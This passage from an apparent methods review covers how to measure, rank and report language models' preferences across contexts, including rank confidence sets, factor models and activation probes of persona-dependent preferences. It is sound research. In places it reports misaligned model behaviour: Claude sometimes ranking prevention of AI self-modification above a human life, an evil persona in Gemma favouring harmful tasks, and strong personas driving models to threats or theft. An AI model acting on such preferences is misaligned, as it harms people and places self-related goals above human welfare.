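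The outcome can also depend on which analyses a researcher includes. Linde and colleagues discuss a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications, which one critic faulted for including so many poor analyses alongside the sound ones that it exaggerated the uncertainty. A researcher could make the opposite mistake by running thousands of nearly identical analyses, which would make any finding look robust.

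In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If the 24 specifications for the towns are equally plausible, the 66.7% result has an m-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. Miao and colleagues estimate m-values by having AI agents analyse the same data many times. But the choices that agents make most often are not necessarily the best ones. In the paper's experiments on social and medical questions, agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data.

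Some analyses give different results because they measure different things. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten values for each of eight open models. Rankings from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with rankings based on how likely the models were to write particular replies to everyday queries. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for reply length. People's questionnaire results did predict which of these replies they identified with, so the two measures can be related.

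An average of the two rankings would describe neither the models' questionnaire answers nor their likely replies. *STONIC* (2026) therefore sets conditions for combining results from different question formats. Each format must give reliable results and enough usable answers, and the results must carry over between formats on the same items. Otherwise, the results for each format should be reported separately. By the same reasoning, the town study should have one curve for willing answers and another for forced ones.

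### Preregistration and held-out templates

A researcher who preregisters a study writes down the analysis before seeing the data. This stops her from choosing the most flattering result, but doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would give a different one. Hung saved the analysis rules in the study's repository before the main run, including a rule that a result within the range of the simulated studies' results would count as no effect. A public registry would have given outsiders stronger proof of the timing.

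The plan also has to be detailed. When Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate, agents with opposing beliefs still reported different results. Researchers should also report small departures from the plan. In the study of everyday norms, the researchers planned to retry each failed call up to three times, but they disclosed that they had not retried 84 failed GPT-5 calls.

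Holding out templates helps detect an analysis that happens to suit one set of wordings. A researcher with 50 templates can use 25 to develop her analysis and the other 25 to test it. If the library's share falls from 63% in the first set to 52% in the second, she may have chosen an analysis that suited the first. This test won't catch a flaw that affects both sets. For example, if the model tends to refuse when it leans towards the pitch, dropping refusals will inflate the library's share in both.

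The three methods work well together. The researcher can use the first half of the templates to find out which choices matter, preregister a grid of those choices, and run the whole grid on the second half. The halves should not share introductions or question wordings, because sharing them would make the second half a weaker test of whether the result holds for new prompts.

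## How should preferences be reported, if not as one ranking?

Most preference studies end with a ranked list. The list may order options by how much one model prefers them, as with the town projects, or models by a score, such as how far left their questionnaire answers lean. Each entry gets a single position, even when that position is uncertain.

A position in a ranking can be uncertain because the study has too few answers to tell close entries apart, which more data will fix, or because the order differs between contexts, which more data will only describe more precisely. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, separate these two problems for leaderboards of AI models. In one of their simulations, ten models did 20 tasks, and they calculated the range of ranks each model would probably hold on a new task. With 10 measurements per task, the average range covered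 57% of the leaderboard. Taking 200 measurements per task narrowed it to 32%, but then tripling the number of tasks only narrowed it to 31%. Most of the remaining width came from models changing places between tasks.

### How to build a rank confidence set

A *rank confidence set* is the range of ranks an option could hold given the statistical uncertainty. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one. The researcher tests the difference between every relevant pair of options, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many options are reliably above and below the option in question.

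Suppose a model rates six projects from 1 to 5, and each project's average rating has an independent standard error of 0.10. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141, so a single test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 × 0.141 = 0.28. But placing the football pitch in a ranking means comparing it with the five other projects, and each comparison could produce a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by five, which raises the required gap to 2.58 × 0.141 = 0.36.

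| Project | Average rating | Set for this rank alone | Sets for all six ranks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | 4.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Library | 3.95 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Football pitch | 3.80 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Museum | 3.70 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Bus shelter | 3.41 | 4–5 | 3–5 |
| Car park | 2.90 | 6 | 6 |

Of the six projects, the pool is reliably above the pitch, and the bus shelter and car park are reliably below it. The library and museum are too close to the pitch to place above or below it, so the pitch must rank between 2 and 4.

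This set gives 95% confidence about the pitch alone. If the researcher wants to publish the whole list with 95% confidence that every set is right, she has to correct for all 15 pairs, which raises the required gap to 0.42. The pitch's lead of 0.39 over the bus shelter is no longer enough, so its set widens to 2–5. She also needs the wider sets if she picks out the most striking option after seeing the results.

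Chetverikov and colleagues improve on Bonferroni by simulating the largest error that chance would produce across all the comparisons. The simulation also accounts for correlated scores, which are common in pairwise studies. A win for one option in these studies is a loss for another, so the difference between two scores is noisier than the formula above implies.

They also describe an exact version of the test for data in which each reply picks one option from the whole list. If a model picks the library 30 times and the pitch 15 times, the test leaves out the other replies and calculates the probability of getting at least 30 heads in 45 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2% before correction for multiple tests.

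A popular shortcut for estimating the uncertainty in each rank is to resample the data many times and record how much the rank changes. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, the resulting ranges contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Sets of ranks built from pairwise tests contained the true rank at least 98% of the time in both cases. Ties between options are likely in preference studies, since a model may be indifferent between many of them.

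In real data, rank sets are often wide in the middle of a list. Chetverikov and colleagues analysed the maths scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA tests of school students. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its rank could have been from 7 to 23, and 12 countries could have been in the top five. Only Colombia could have been last. Preference lists that run from saving lives to losing money are probably similar, with ranks that are clear at the extremes and uncertain in the middle.

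### New replies, new wordings or new contexts?

The width of a rank set depends on what the researcher counts as an independent observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models by their answers to MMLU questions on 57 subjects, under 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as independent, the models had a clear order. When they treated each subject as one observation, the rank sets overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The ranks were precise again when they treated each wording as one observation.

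Each model's average score was the same in all three analyses. Only the standard errors changed, because the first analysis applies to the test as it stands, the second to new subjects, and the third to new wordings. A preference study that makes claims about new contexts likewise needs standard errors based on the variation between contexts.

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and testing whether a difference exceeds it. A preference researcher could do the same with choice shares, so that a share of 50.5% doesn't rank one option above another.

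### Predicting a rank in a new context

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini also show how to predict a model's rank on an untested task. To apply their method to options, a researcher would build a rank set for the pitch in each context. She would then take the best rank from each set, discard a fixed share of the most extreme ones, and do the same with the worst ranks. The remaining range is a *prediction interval* for the pitch's rank in a new context.

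The method doesn't require a normal distribution, but it needs many contexts. If the sets within each context have 95% confidence, it takes at least 39 contexts to guarantee that the final interval will be right in 90% of new contexts. With five contexts, the number Trhlik and colleagues used, the guarantee cannot exceed about 62% unless the interval covers the whole list.

The guarantee also assumes that the tested contexts and the new one are independent draws from the same population. Trhlik and colleagues chose their five contexts to differ from one another, so even the 62% would not strictly apply. The researcher should still publish the set for each context, because two models can have identical prediction intervals for different reasons. This happened in a league table of models for tabular data, where one model had an uncertain rank on most datasets, while the other had a precise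 rank on some and an uncertain one on others.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate ranks for a stated kind of prompt. They use a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model's score depends on features x of the prompt, such as its length or topic:

θi(x) = β0i + βi·x

They fitted this to votes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Among ten models, Qwen-Max ranked first on prompts tagged only as code, with plausible ranks of 1–4, and last on prompts tagged only as specific, with plausible ranks of 6–10. In a separate analysis of five older models, GPT-4-1106 was reliably first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's plausible ranks were 1–5, so the data did not support any ordering of the models.

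To use this method on a model's own preferences, a researcher would replace the language models with options, the human votes with the model's choices, and the prompt features with persona, language or task. Three of its assumptions then become harder to meet:

- Votes from many people are roughly independent, but replies to one template share that template's effect. The standard errors have to allow for this.
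- The scores must stay within limits. If a model picks the library every time, the fitted gap between the library and its rival can grow without limit. Kang's finding that most probabilities were above 99% suggests that this could happen often. Ranking options by their average win rate avoids the problem.
- The formula adds up the effects of the features, so it would need extra terms for interactions such as the one between language and persona in the library example.

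### Same average, different spread

Rank sets show how certain an order is, but not how an option's support varies between contexts. Suppose the researcher samples ten contexts, and contexts 7 to 10 involve planning a budget. In each context, the model makes 400 choices between the library and a fixed list of rival projects, and another 400 between the swimming pool and the same rivals. The table gives the percentage of choices each project won.

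| Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 58 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 63 | 60 | 56 | 64 | 59 | 61 |
| Swimming pool | 80 | 74 | 78 | 70 | 76 | 72 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 35 |

Both projects average 60%, so a ranking by average would call them tied. Other summaries separate them.

| Summary | Library | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 60% |
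| Median | 60% | 71% |
| Lowest share | 56% | 25% |
| Standard deviation between contexts | 2.6 points | 20.5 points |
| Contexts in which it does better than the other | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With 400 choices per context, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The library's results are therefore consistent with the same underlying share in every context, but the pool's results vary too much for that. Collecting ten times as many replies in the same ten contexts would hardly change the pool's standard deviation. Testing 100 contexts instead would reduce the standard error of the pool's average share from 6.5 points to about 2, but the standard deviation across contexts would still be about 20 points.

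The best summary depends on what the reader needs to know. A reader who wants to predict which project will do better in a randomly drawn context needs the pool's figure of 6 in 10 contexts. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten contexts, and its 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%. If the shares within each context are also noisy, the wrong project will often come out ahead in close contests, which pulls the estimate towards one half.

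A safety researcher may care more about the worst case. Claude ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a human death mainly when it was writing a school essay, and an average over contexts could hide that. But the lowest of 50 results will usually be lower than the lowest of ten, so a worst case means little unless the study also reports how many contexts it tested. A less extreme figure, such as the tenth percentile, is easier to compare between studies. PromptEval can estimate such percentiles over many templates with little compute, though only for effects that all the options share.

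### Who chooses the weights?

The averages of 60% give every context equal weight, which assumes that the contexts are equally common in real use. The pool averages 75% in the first six contexts and 37.5% in the four budget contexts, while the library averages 60% in both groups. The pool's weighted average is 71% if budget planning makes up 10% of real use, and 49% if it makes up 70%.

A researcher who doesn't know the real proportions of use can still calculate the proportion at which the conclusion changes. In this example, the pool leads when budget planning makes up less than 40% of use. A reader with a rough idea of how people use the model can apply that threshold without accepting the researcher's weights.

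Weighting contexts by frequency suits questions about typical behaviour, but it can hide a rare and dangerous context. A study of military uses, for example, should report such a context separately. Unequal weights also make an average less precise. If one of ten contexts gets 90% of the weight, the other nine add very little information to the average.

### Profiles across askers

Törnberg and Schimmel propose describing a model's political leaning as a response profile, meaning its answers to a range of realistic askers. Their results for four models show why this matters for ranking models. The scores are averages on the Political Compass Test, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

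| Model | No stated identity | Conservative Republican asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 |

When the asker states no identity, the four models are within a quarter of a point of one another, and GPT-4o is the second closest to the centre. But GPT-4o is the only one that stays on the left when the asker is conservative. A ranking based on the first column alone would not show this difference, which is the largest between these models.

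A profile should also include the share of questions the model answered. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports stances on Catalan independence for users with five different views. One assistant took a position in 65% to 82% of its replies, depending on the user, while Claude refused 96% of the time. On a scale where 5 is the midpoint, the first assistant's positions averaged 1.74 for strong unionists and 9.81 for strong supporters of independence.

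The study gives two averages for each kind of user, one that counts refusals as 5 and one that leaves them out. Counting refusals as 5 makes Claude look like a consistent moderate, although it almost never took a position, and makes the other assistant seem less accommodating than it was. If 70% of replies average 1.74 and the rest count as 5, the combined average is 2.7. The other assistant took a position only 19% of the time when first asked but at least 95% of the time when the user pressed it, a difference that a single refusal rate for the whole conversation would hide.

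Profiles can depend on the answer format too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), scores from multiple-choice and open-ended answers correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political centre in 71% of cases.

### What a study should publish

Trhlik and colleagues propose that any general claim about a model's preferences should come with the contexts that produced it. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend publishing scores alongside ranks, because ranks hide the size of the gaps. Together with the problems found in other preference studies, these proposals suggest that a study should publish:

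- the exact model version, the dates of the calls, and the settings, including temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any earlier turns
- the contexts the claim is meant to cover, how the researcher sampled them, and the weight of each
- the number of fresh replies to each prompt, and the results for each option order
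- the number of refusals, neutral answers and unreadable replies for each option and context, and how the analysis treated them
- the variance components, and whether they are on the probability or log-odds scale
- the score and standard error for each option in each context, and what the standard error treats as independent
- the rank sets, and whether the 95% confidence applies to one rank or to all of them
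- the raw replies and the analysis code

Most of this can go in an appendix or a data file. A short summary for the library and the pool could read: "Averaged over ten equally weighted contexts, each project won 60% of its comparisons. The library won 56% to 64% in every context. The pool won 70% to 80% in six contexts but only 25% to 50% in the four that involved a budget." This is hardly longer than a ranking, and it shows when the pool is likely to lose.

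Rank sets can be hard to read when a list has 50 options. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) simplifies them by labelling each option as reliably in the top ten (or another chosen number), reliably outside it, or unresolved. A researcher can also publish only the parts of the order that the data support. In the table of six projects, the data support placing the pool first, the car park last and the library above the bus shelter, but leave the rest of the order unresolved.

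### What it costs

A study that has already collected its replies can report rank sets and percentiles without extra calls, but covering more contexts requires new ones. For each model, Trhlik and colleagues compared 1,225 pairs of outcomes in both orders, with ten repeats in each of five contexts, for a total of 122,500 choices. Using one repeat in each of 50 contexts would take the same number. Each outcome would still appear in 98 choices per context, enough to estimate its win rate with a standard error of at most five points. The rank sets within each context would be wider, and the researcher would need a small pilot with repeats to measure the noise. But the study would have enough contexts for a 90% prediction interval, if the researcher could find 50 realistic ones and sample them properly.

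Sharing information between contexts can also reduce the number of calls needed. Li and colleagues assume that scores on different tasks are combinations of a few underlying patterns. They tested this on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and ten kinds of task. To decide whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten on each task, they corrected for all the tasks at once. Their method gave a verdict in 87% of cases, compared with 61% when they analysed each task separately. For maths alone, however, the separate analysis gave a narrower range of ranks when they used all the votes.

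Using this method for preferences would mean assuming that a few patterns explain how the options' scores change between contexts. That is plausible for similar writing tasks, but riskier if one unusual persona reverses a single pair of options, because the method might remove the reversal as noise.

### When one number is enough

A single ranking or score is sometimes enough. A company that uses a model for one task, with one system prompt, can measure the model's preferences in that setting and ignore other settings. The result still needs an error bar, and the company has to repeat the test if the prompt or the model changes.

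One number is also enough when the contexts agree. The library's 60% describes all ten of its results well, so listing them separately would add little. The pool's 60% is not close to any of its ten results, so it should be reported with their spread.

Developers may also want one number to track successive versions of a model. This works if the prompts, the contexts and the weights used to combine the results stay the same, although opposite changes in different contexts can cancel out.

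## Is there a core of preferences that holds across contexts?

A full profile of a model's preferences in every tested context doesn't settle whether those preferences have anything in common. Researchers can mean three different things when they say that a model has a core of preferences, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Some people use "core" to mean an average over contexts, such as the library's 55% across the eight cells of the earlier table. An average always exists, even when no single context resembles it, so it isn't evidence of stability. Others mean a common statistical factor, which is a single score per option that accounts for most of the results in every context. A search for such a factor can fail, so finding one is more informative about the model. "Core" can also mean a shared internal representation, where the model uses the same encoding in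 every context for how much it favours an option. The encoding can be shared even if the preferences reverse from one persona to the next.

### Fitting a common factor

The factor model for the score y of an option in a context is

y(option, context) = τ(context) + λ(context) · θ(option) + remainder

Here θ is the option's position on the factor and stays the same in every context, while τ is the average score in one context. The *loading* λ measures how strongly the factor affects scores in that context. Doubling every θ and halving every λ would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so researchers fix the scale of θ in advance. The table shows invented ratings with no remainder.

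| Context | τ | λ | Library (θ = 1) | Football pitch (θ = 0) | Car park (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Customer service chat | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Contrarian persona | 3.4 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The customer service chat halves the gaps between the projects but keeps their order. The contrarian persona has a negative loading, so it reverses the order. The remainder covers anything specific to one option in one context, such as the extra points a football coach persona gives the pitch.

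The variance-components model described earlier is the special case in which every loading is 1. Under that model, the smaller gaps in the customer service chat would count as an interaction, even though the options are in the same order. If every loading is positive and the remainders are small compared with the gaps, the options keep their order in every context, which a preference core requires.

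### The result depends on the contexts

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to look for preferences shared across contexts. It finds the weighted sum of the contexts' scores that accounts for the largest share of the total variance.

Suppose a researcher scores many options in a news article, a school essay and a customer service chat, and the scores in any two of these contexts correlate at 0.8. If she standardizes the scores in each context to a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The first principal component accounts for 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 of it, or 87%.

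She then adds an evil persona whose scores correlate at −0.15 with those in each of the other contexts. The total variance is now 4. By symmetry, the three original contexts get the same weight a in the component, and the persona gets a weight b. The variance v of the component has to satisfy

2.6a − 0.15b = va

−0.45a + b = vb

The larger solution is v = 2.64, so the first component now accounts for only 66% of the variance.

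| | Three contexts | Three contexts and the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 87% | 66% |
| Loading of each original context | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Loading of the persona | – | −0.25 |

The model's answers in the original contexts are the same in both analyses, and the loadings of those contexts hardly change. The 87% and the 66% are both correct but describe different sets of contexts. A researcher who excludes the persona because it is role-play will report a stronger core than one who includes it.

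The example also shows how a component differs from an average. The plain average of all four contexts correlates at +0.20 with the persona's scores, because it includes them, whereas the component correlates with them at −0.25.

The percentage of variance that the first principal component explains also depends on the number of contexts. If every pair of contexts correlates at 0.8, the component explains 87% with three contexts and 82% with ten. It absorbs some of the variance that the contexts don't share, and it absorbs more when there are few contexts. The factor model separates out that variance and gives 80% in both cases. Percentages from principal component analysis are therefore hard to compare between studies.

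### Do the questions measure the same thing in every context?

If a model's ratings change with the persona, its preferences may have changed, or the questions may work differently under the new persona. Psychologists test for the latter by checking *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests with tests designed for AI, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

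F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the answer, ξ is the underlying quantity, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that once ξ is known, the group provides no further information about the answer. In a preference study, the groups could be personas and ξ could be an option's worth under the current persona. Two options with equal worth should then get the same distribution of answers to a given template, whichever persona the model has.

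To test this, the researcher asks about every option with several templates. She fits the factor model under each persona, with templates in place of contexts, and adds constraints one at a time.

| Step | What has to match between personas | What a pass allows her to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which templates measure which factor | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between options |
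| Scalar | The values of τ as well | Average levels |
| Residual | The variance of the remainders as well | Raw scores, including their spread |

The test stops if a constraint makes the fit much worse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real people with people simulated by a language model, and allowed the CFI, a standard fit index where 1 is a perfect fit, to change by at most 0.010 at each step. The comparison failed at the configural step. In a separate comparison of men and women, the questionnaire passed the configural step and part of the metric step.

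Passing all four steps would not establish a preference core. Suppose every template ranks the library first without a persona and last with the football coach persona. The templates could pass every test because they agree with each other in each condition, even though the preference changed between conditions. The researcher still has to compare how the options rank with and without the persona.

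In forced pairwise choices, τ cancels out, as other main effects of context do, so she cannot test the scalar step. A failure at the metric step is also ambiguous, because a smaller loading has the same effect on the choices as more random answering.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to such tests because even human data often fail them, especially across populations, and considers them irrelevant to how well a model can simulate a personality. The objection is fair for simulation, but a researcher comparing the size of a preference under two personas still needs the loadings to match.

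### Predicting choices in a new context

A more direct test is to leave one context out, estimate the options' positions from the other contexts, and predict the choices in the one left out. Suppose these predictions are right 85% of the time, and asking the same questions again in that context would predict its choices 92% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the common factor provides 35 of the 42 percentage points that any method could add over guessing.

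Predicting choices in a new context is a harder test of utilities than the usual held-out accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, held out pairs of options but asked about them in the same way as the rest, so their high accuracy does not show whether the utilities would carry over to another context.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closer to finding a core of preferences that holds across contexts. It studied three games in which players contribute to a shared fund, pay to avert a possible loss, or harvest a stock that can run out. From a model's choices in one game, it estimated the weight the model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, as well as how far the model planned ahead and how often it chose at random. Estimates from one game had some success in predicting choices in the others,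 but preferences from a separate set of 15 elicitation tasks, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict choices in the games.

The options differ between the games, so a set of weights carries over rather than a ranking. However, the weights may not be the language model's own. Except in a control condition, the prompts used 24 profiles to tell the model what to care about. The same instructions applied in every game, and they could account for much of the successful prediction.

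### Few studies have tested for a common factor

No published study appears to have fitted a common factor to one model's preferences over a fixed list of options across many contexts and tested that factor for invariance. The existing factor studies mostly analyse differences between models. Kovač and colleagues describe this distinction using two terms from psychology. Rank-order stability means individuals keep their positions relative to one another, while ipsative stability means one individual's values keep their order. The claim that a model has a core of preferences is about ipsative stability.

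Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to rate 300 statements and scenarios about typical model behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Five factors, including caution and verbosity, appeared in both halves of the data. But a strict version of the factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of only 0.528, below the usual minimum of 0.90. The models' rankings on statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same behaviour, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models' self-descriptions also had a correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. A factor can therefore replicate within one question format without carrying over to another format or to behaviour.

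Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, combined 33 models with 21 prompts that steered them towards particular values. They treated each of the 693 combinations as a separate individual and found five factors, including risk-taking and rule-following. This analysis mixes differences between models with differences caused by the prompts, so it cannot show whether any one model keeps its values when the prompt changes. Analysing each model's 21 prompts as 21 contexts might answer that question with the same data.

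*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that factor loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from those estimated from people's answers. A model's score on a human test therefore may not mean what the same score means for a person.

### Looking for a shared representation

The most detailed evidence on preferences across personas comes from studying the models' internals. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. They used these choices to fit utilities for 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests.

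They then looked for the utilities in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The list x contains the activations at the end of the user's message, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. In Gemma, x has 5,376 numbers. The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on others.

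| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on tasks from a topic left out of the fit | 0.83 | 0.87 |

In both models, this probe did better than one fitted to a separate program's numerical summary of the task text, so it was probably picking up more than the subject of each task.

The researchers compared seven personas in Gemma to find out whether they share this representation. The default, which they call the Assistant, had no persona instructions. The other six were a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character, and an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers chose personas with clearly different preferences, and no two personas' utilities correlated above 0.51.

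The evil persona provides the clearest test. Its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences would predict the evil persona's slightly worse than chance. But when the Assistant's probe was applied to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated at +0.243 with that persona's utilities. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another persona's activations, the probe predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did.

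The transfer is real but limited. A correlation of 0.243 corresponds to about 6% of the variance, and the average correlation across the 42 combinations, about 0.44, corresponds to about 19%. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the current version says only that some preference information transfers.

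Transfer also varied with how the model acquired its persona. In a small Llama model, the probe carried over to 11 versions trained to have different characters. But in Qwen, the correlations between the Assistant and a version trained to be sadistic were −0.10 and 0.05, depending on which of the two the probe came from. The studies used different models and training methods, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

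A probe can pick up a pattern that the model does not use. To check whether Gemma uses this one, Gilg and colleagues changed its activations along the probe's direction, raising them for one task and lowering them for the other. The share of choices for the raised task went from about 1% to 99% across the range they tested. This is good evidence that the direction can affect choices in Gemma, but a small trial on Qwen found almost no effect.

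### Why a shared representation is not a shared set of values

The probe's weights w can stay the same while the activations x change. Suppose the probe scores the library 2 and the pitch −1 without a persona, but the library −1 and the pitch 2 with the football coach persona. The model still represents value in the same way, but its preference has reversed. Similarly, two people can mean the same thing by "good" and apply it to opposite things.

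Gemma shows this kind of reversal. Gilg and colleagues compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions of the same tasks, reading the probe after the model's reply. On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower when Gemma was acting as the Assistant and 1.15 points higher when it was acting as the evil persona. The probe fitted to the text summary did not reverse, so the words in the conversation probably don't explain the change.

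Some researchers suspect that a single underlying agent, with preferences of its own, plays every persona. If so, traces of those preferences might appear whichever persona the model adopts. Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces in the probes' errors. They applied a probe trained on one persona to a second persona and examined what the predictions resembled apart from the second persona's preferences. The predictions resembled the first persona's preferences (a correlation of 0.67) more than the Assistant's (0.29).

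The researchers also tested whether every probe might still be weakly drawn towards the Assistant, by removing the influence of the persona that had supplied the probe. The remaining predictions resembled the mathematician most. The Assistant came second, but too close to two other personas to separate it from them. The researchers found no clear sign of a persona-independent attractor. This is evidence against an underlying agent with the Assistant's preferences, but the test compared the remaining predictions only with the seven personas in the study, so it could have missed an agent whose preferences resembled none of them.

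An analysis of 16 personas, from which the researchers selected most of the final set, also gives a rough idea of how much structure the personas' preferences share. Across 500 tasks, the first two components explained 52% of the variance in utilities, compared with about 12.5% expected for 16 unrelated personas with equal variance. The personas therefore had a good deal in common, but the two components left almost half of the variance unexplained.

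### Position one: a stable core

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such a core exists. They asked 106 models 150,000 questions each across 625 scenarios, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people on ten value dimensions. Advanced models clustered at the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of people within any single country. The paper calls the centre of a model's answers its "value core".

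That centre is an average, so every model would have one however much its answers changed with the context. The small spread is more informative, but it is measured against differences between thousands of people. One person who answered the same questions repeatedly might vary even less than the model. The paper also reports that simple prompts can shift some value dimensions, so those dimensions cannot be part of a core that holds across prompts.

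Trhlik and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that the broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed across five deployment contexts. It is therefore plausible that preferences between very different outcomes form a core that holds across tasks without an assigned character. This would become doubtful if rankings from many ordinary tasks failed to predict choices in a new one, or predicted only the easy comparisons. A persona that reverses the ranking is evidence against a core only if the core is supposed to cover personas too.

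### Position two: a default character among others

On this view, stable preferences belong to a character and not to the model as a whole. Training makes the helpful assistant the default character, but the model can play others with different preferences. *Incoherent Values?* cites studies in which personas correspond to stable internal representations, which suggests that they are more than a surface style. Gilg and colleagues' results fit this view well. When they told Gemma "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities correlated at 0.975 with those it had under no instruction, so the default seems to be a definite character. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that if AI welfare matters and depends on having broadly consistent preferences, personas are better candidates for welfare than models.

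A model can still show its default Assistant persona when it plays someone else. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to be an engineer and then asked whether it was a large language model. It said that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers moved its activations away from the Assistant, it was more likely to deny being a language model.

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's default contributes to the decisions of a character it plays. Six models continued 40 stories from a point partway through, playing the main characters. For 3,846 decisions, the researchers removed the character's personality and goals from the prompt, kept the facts of the situation, and asked what the model would do. A judge model rated how forcefully each character acted on a five-step scale, where the lowest step was giving way and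 the highest was crossing a line, for example by theft or threats.

In about three-quarters of decisions, the model's default action was within the range that suited the character. The persona demonstrably changed the rating in fewer than one in five. When the default fell outside the character's range, it was usually more cautious. But when a persona called for crossing a line, five of the six models did so about four times in five, so a strong enough persona can override the default.

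The three-in-four figure may exaggerate the default's influence. If most decisions in a story call for moderate action, a moderate default will match most characters by coincidence. Swapping in another character's persona at the same decision would show how much agreement to expect by chance. The scale also measures how forcefully characters act rather than what they want.

Two results would count against this position. If every persona's choices reflected the Assistant's preferences more strongly than any other character's, a core beneath the personas would be more likely. If the Assistant's preferences varied as much between ordinary tasks as preferences vary between characters, it would make little sense to describe the Assistant as one character.

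### Position three: no preference apart from context

Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), an opinion piece by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, states this view most plainly. Mastykarz argues that a model that recommends the web framework React in an empty chat will recommend its rival Svelte in a project that already contains Svelte files, and concludes that the first answer reflects only what was common in the training data. The piece reports no experiment, but the idea appears in earlier research. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) proposed that a model contains many perspectives and that the context brings out one of them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, likewise says the evidence on models challenges the assumption that values are stable across situations.

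*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports very large effects of context. The researchers showed 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different sources. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Rankings from direct questions about the sources often differed from rankings based on these choices.

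The models may still have stable preferences despite these reversals. Someone who always prefers the most relevant expert will choose a medical journal for one paper and a computer vision conference for another. A developer who always prefers to match existing code will choose Svelte in the Svelte project. In both cases, the same rule leads to different choices because the facts differ, as with the weights that carried over between games.

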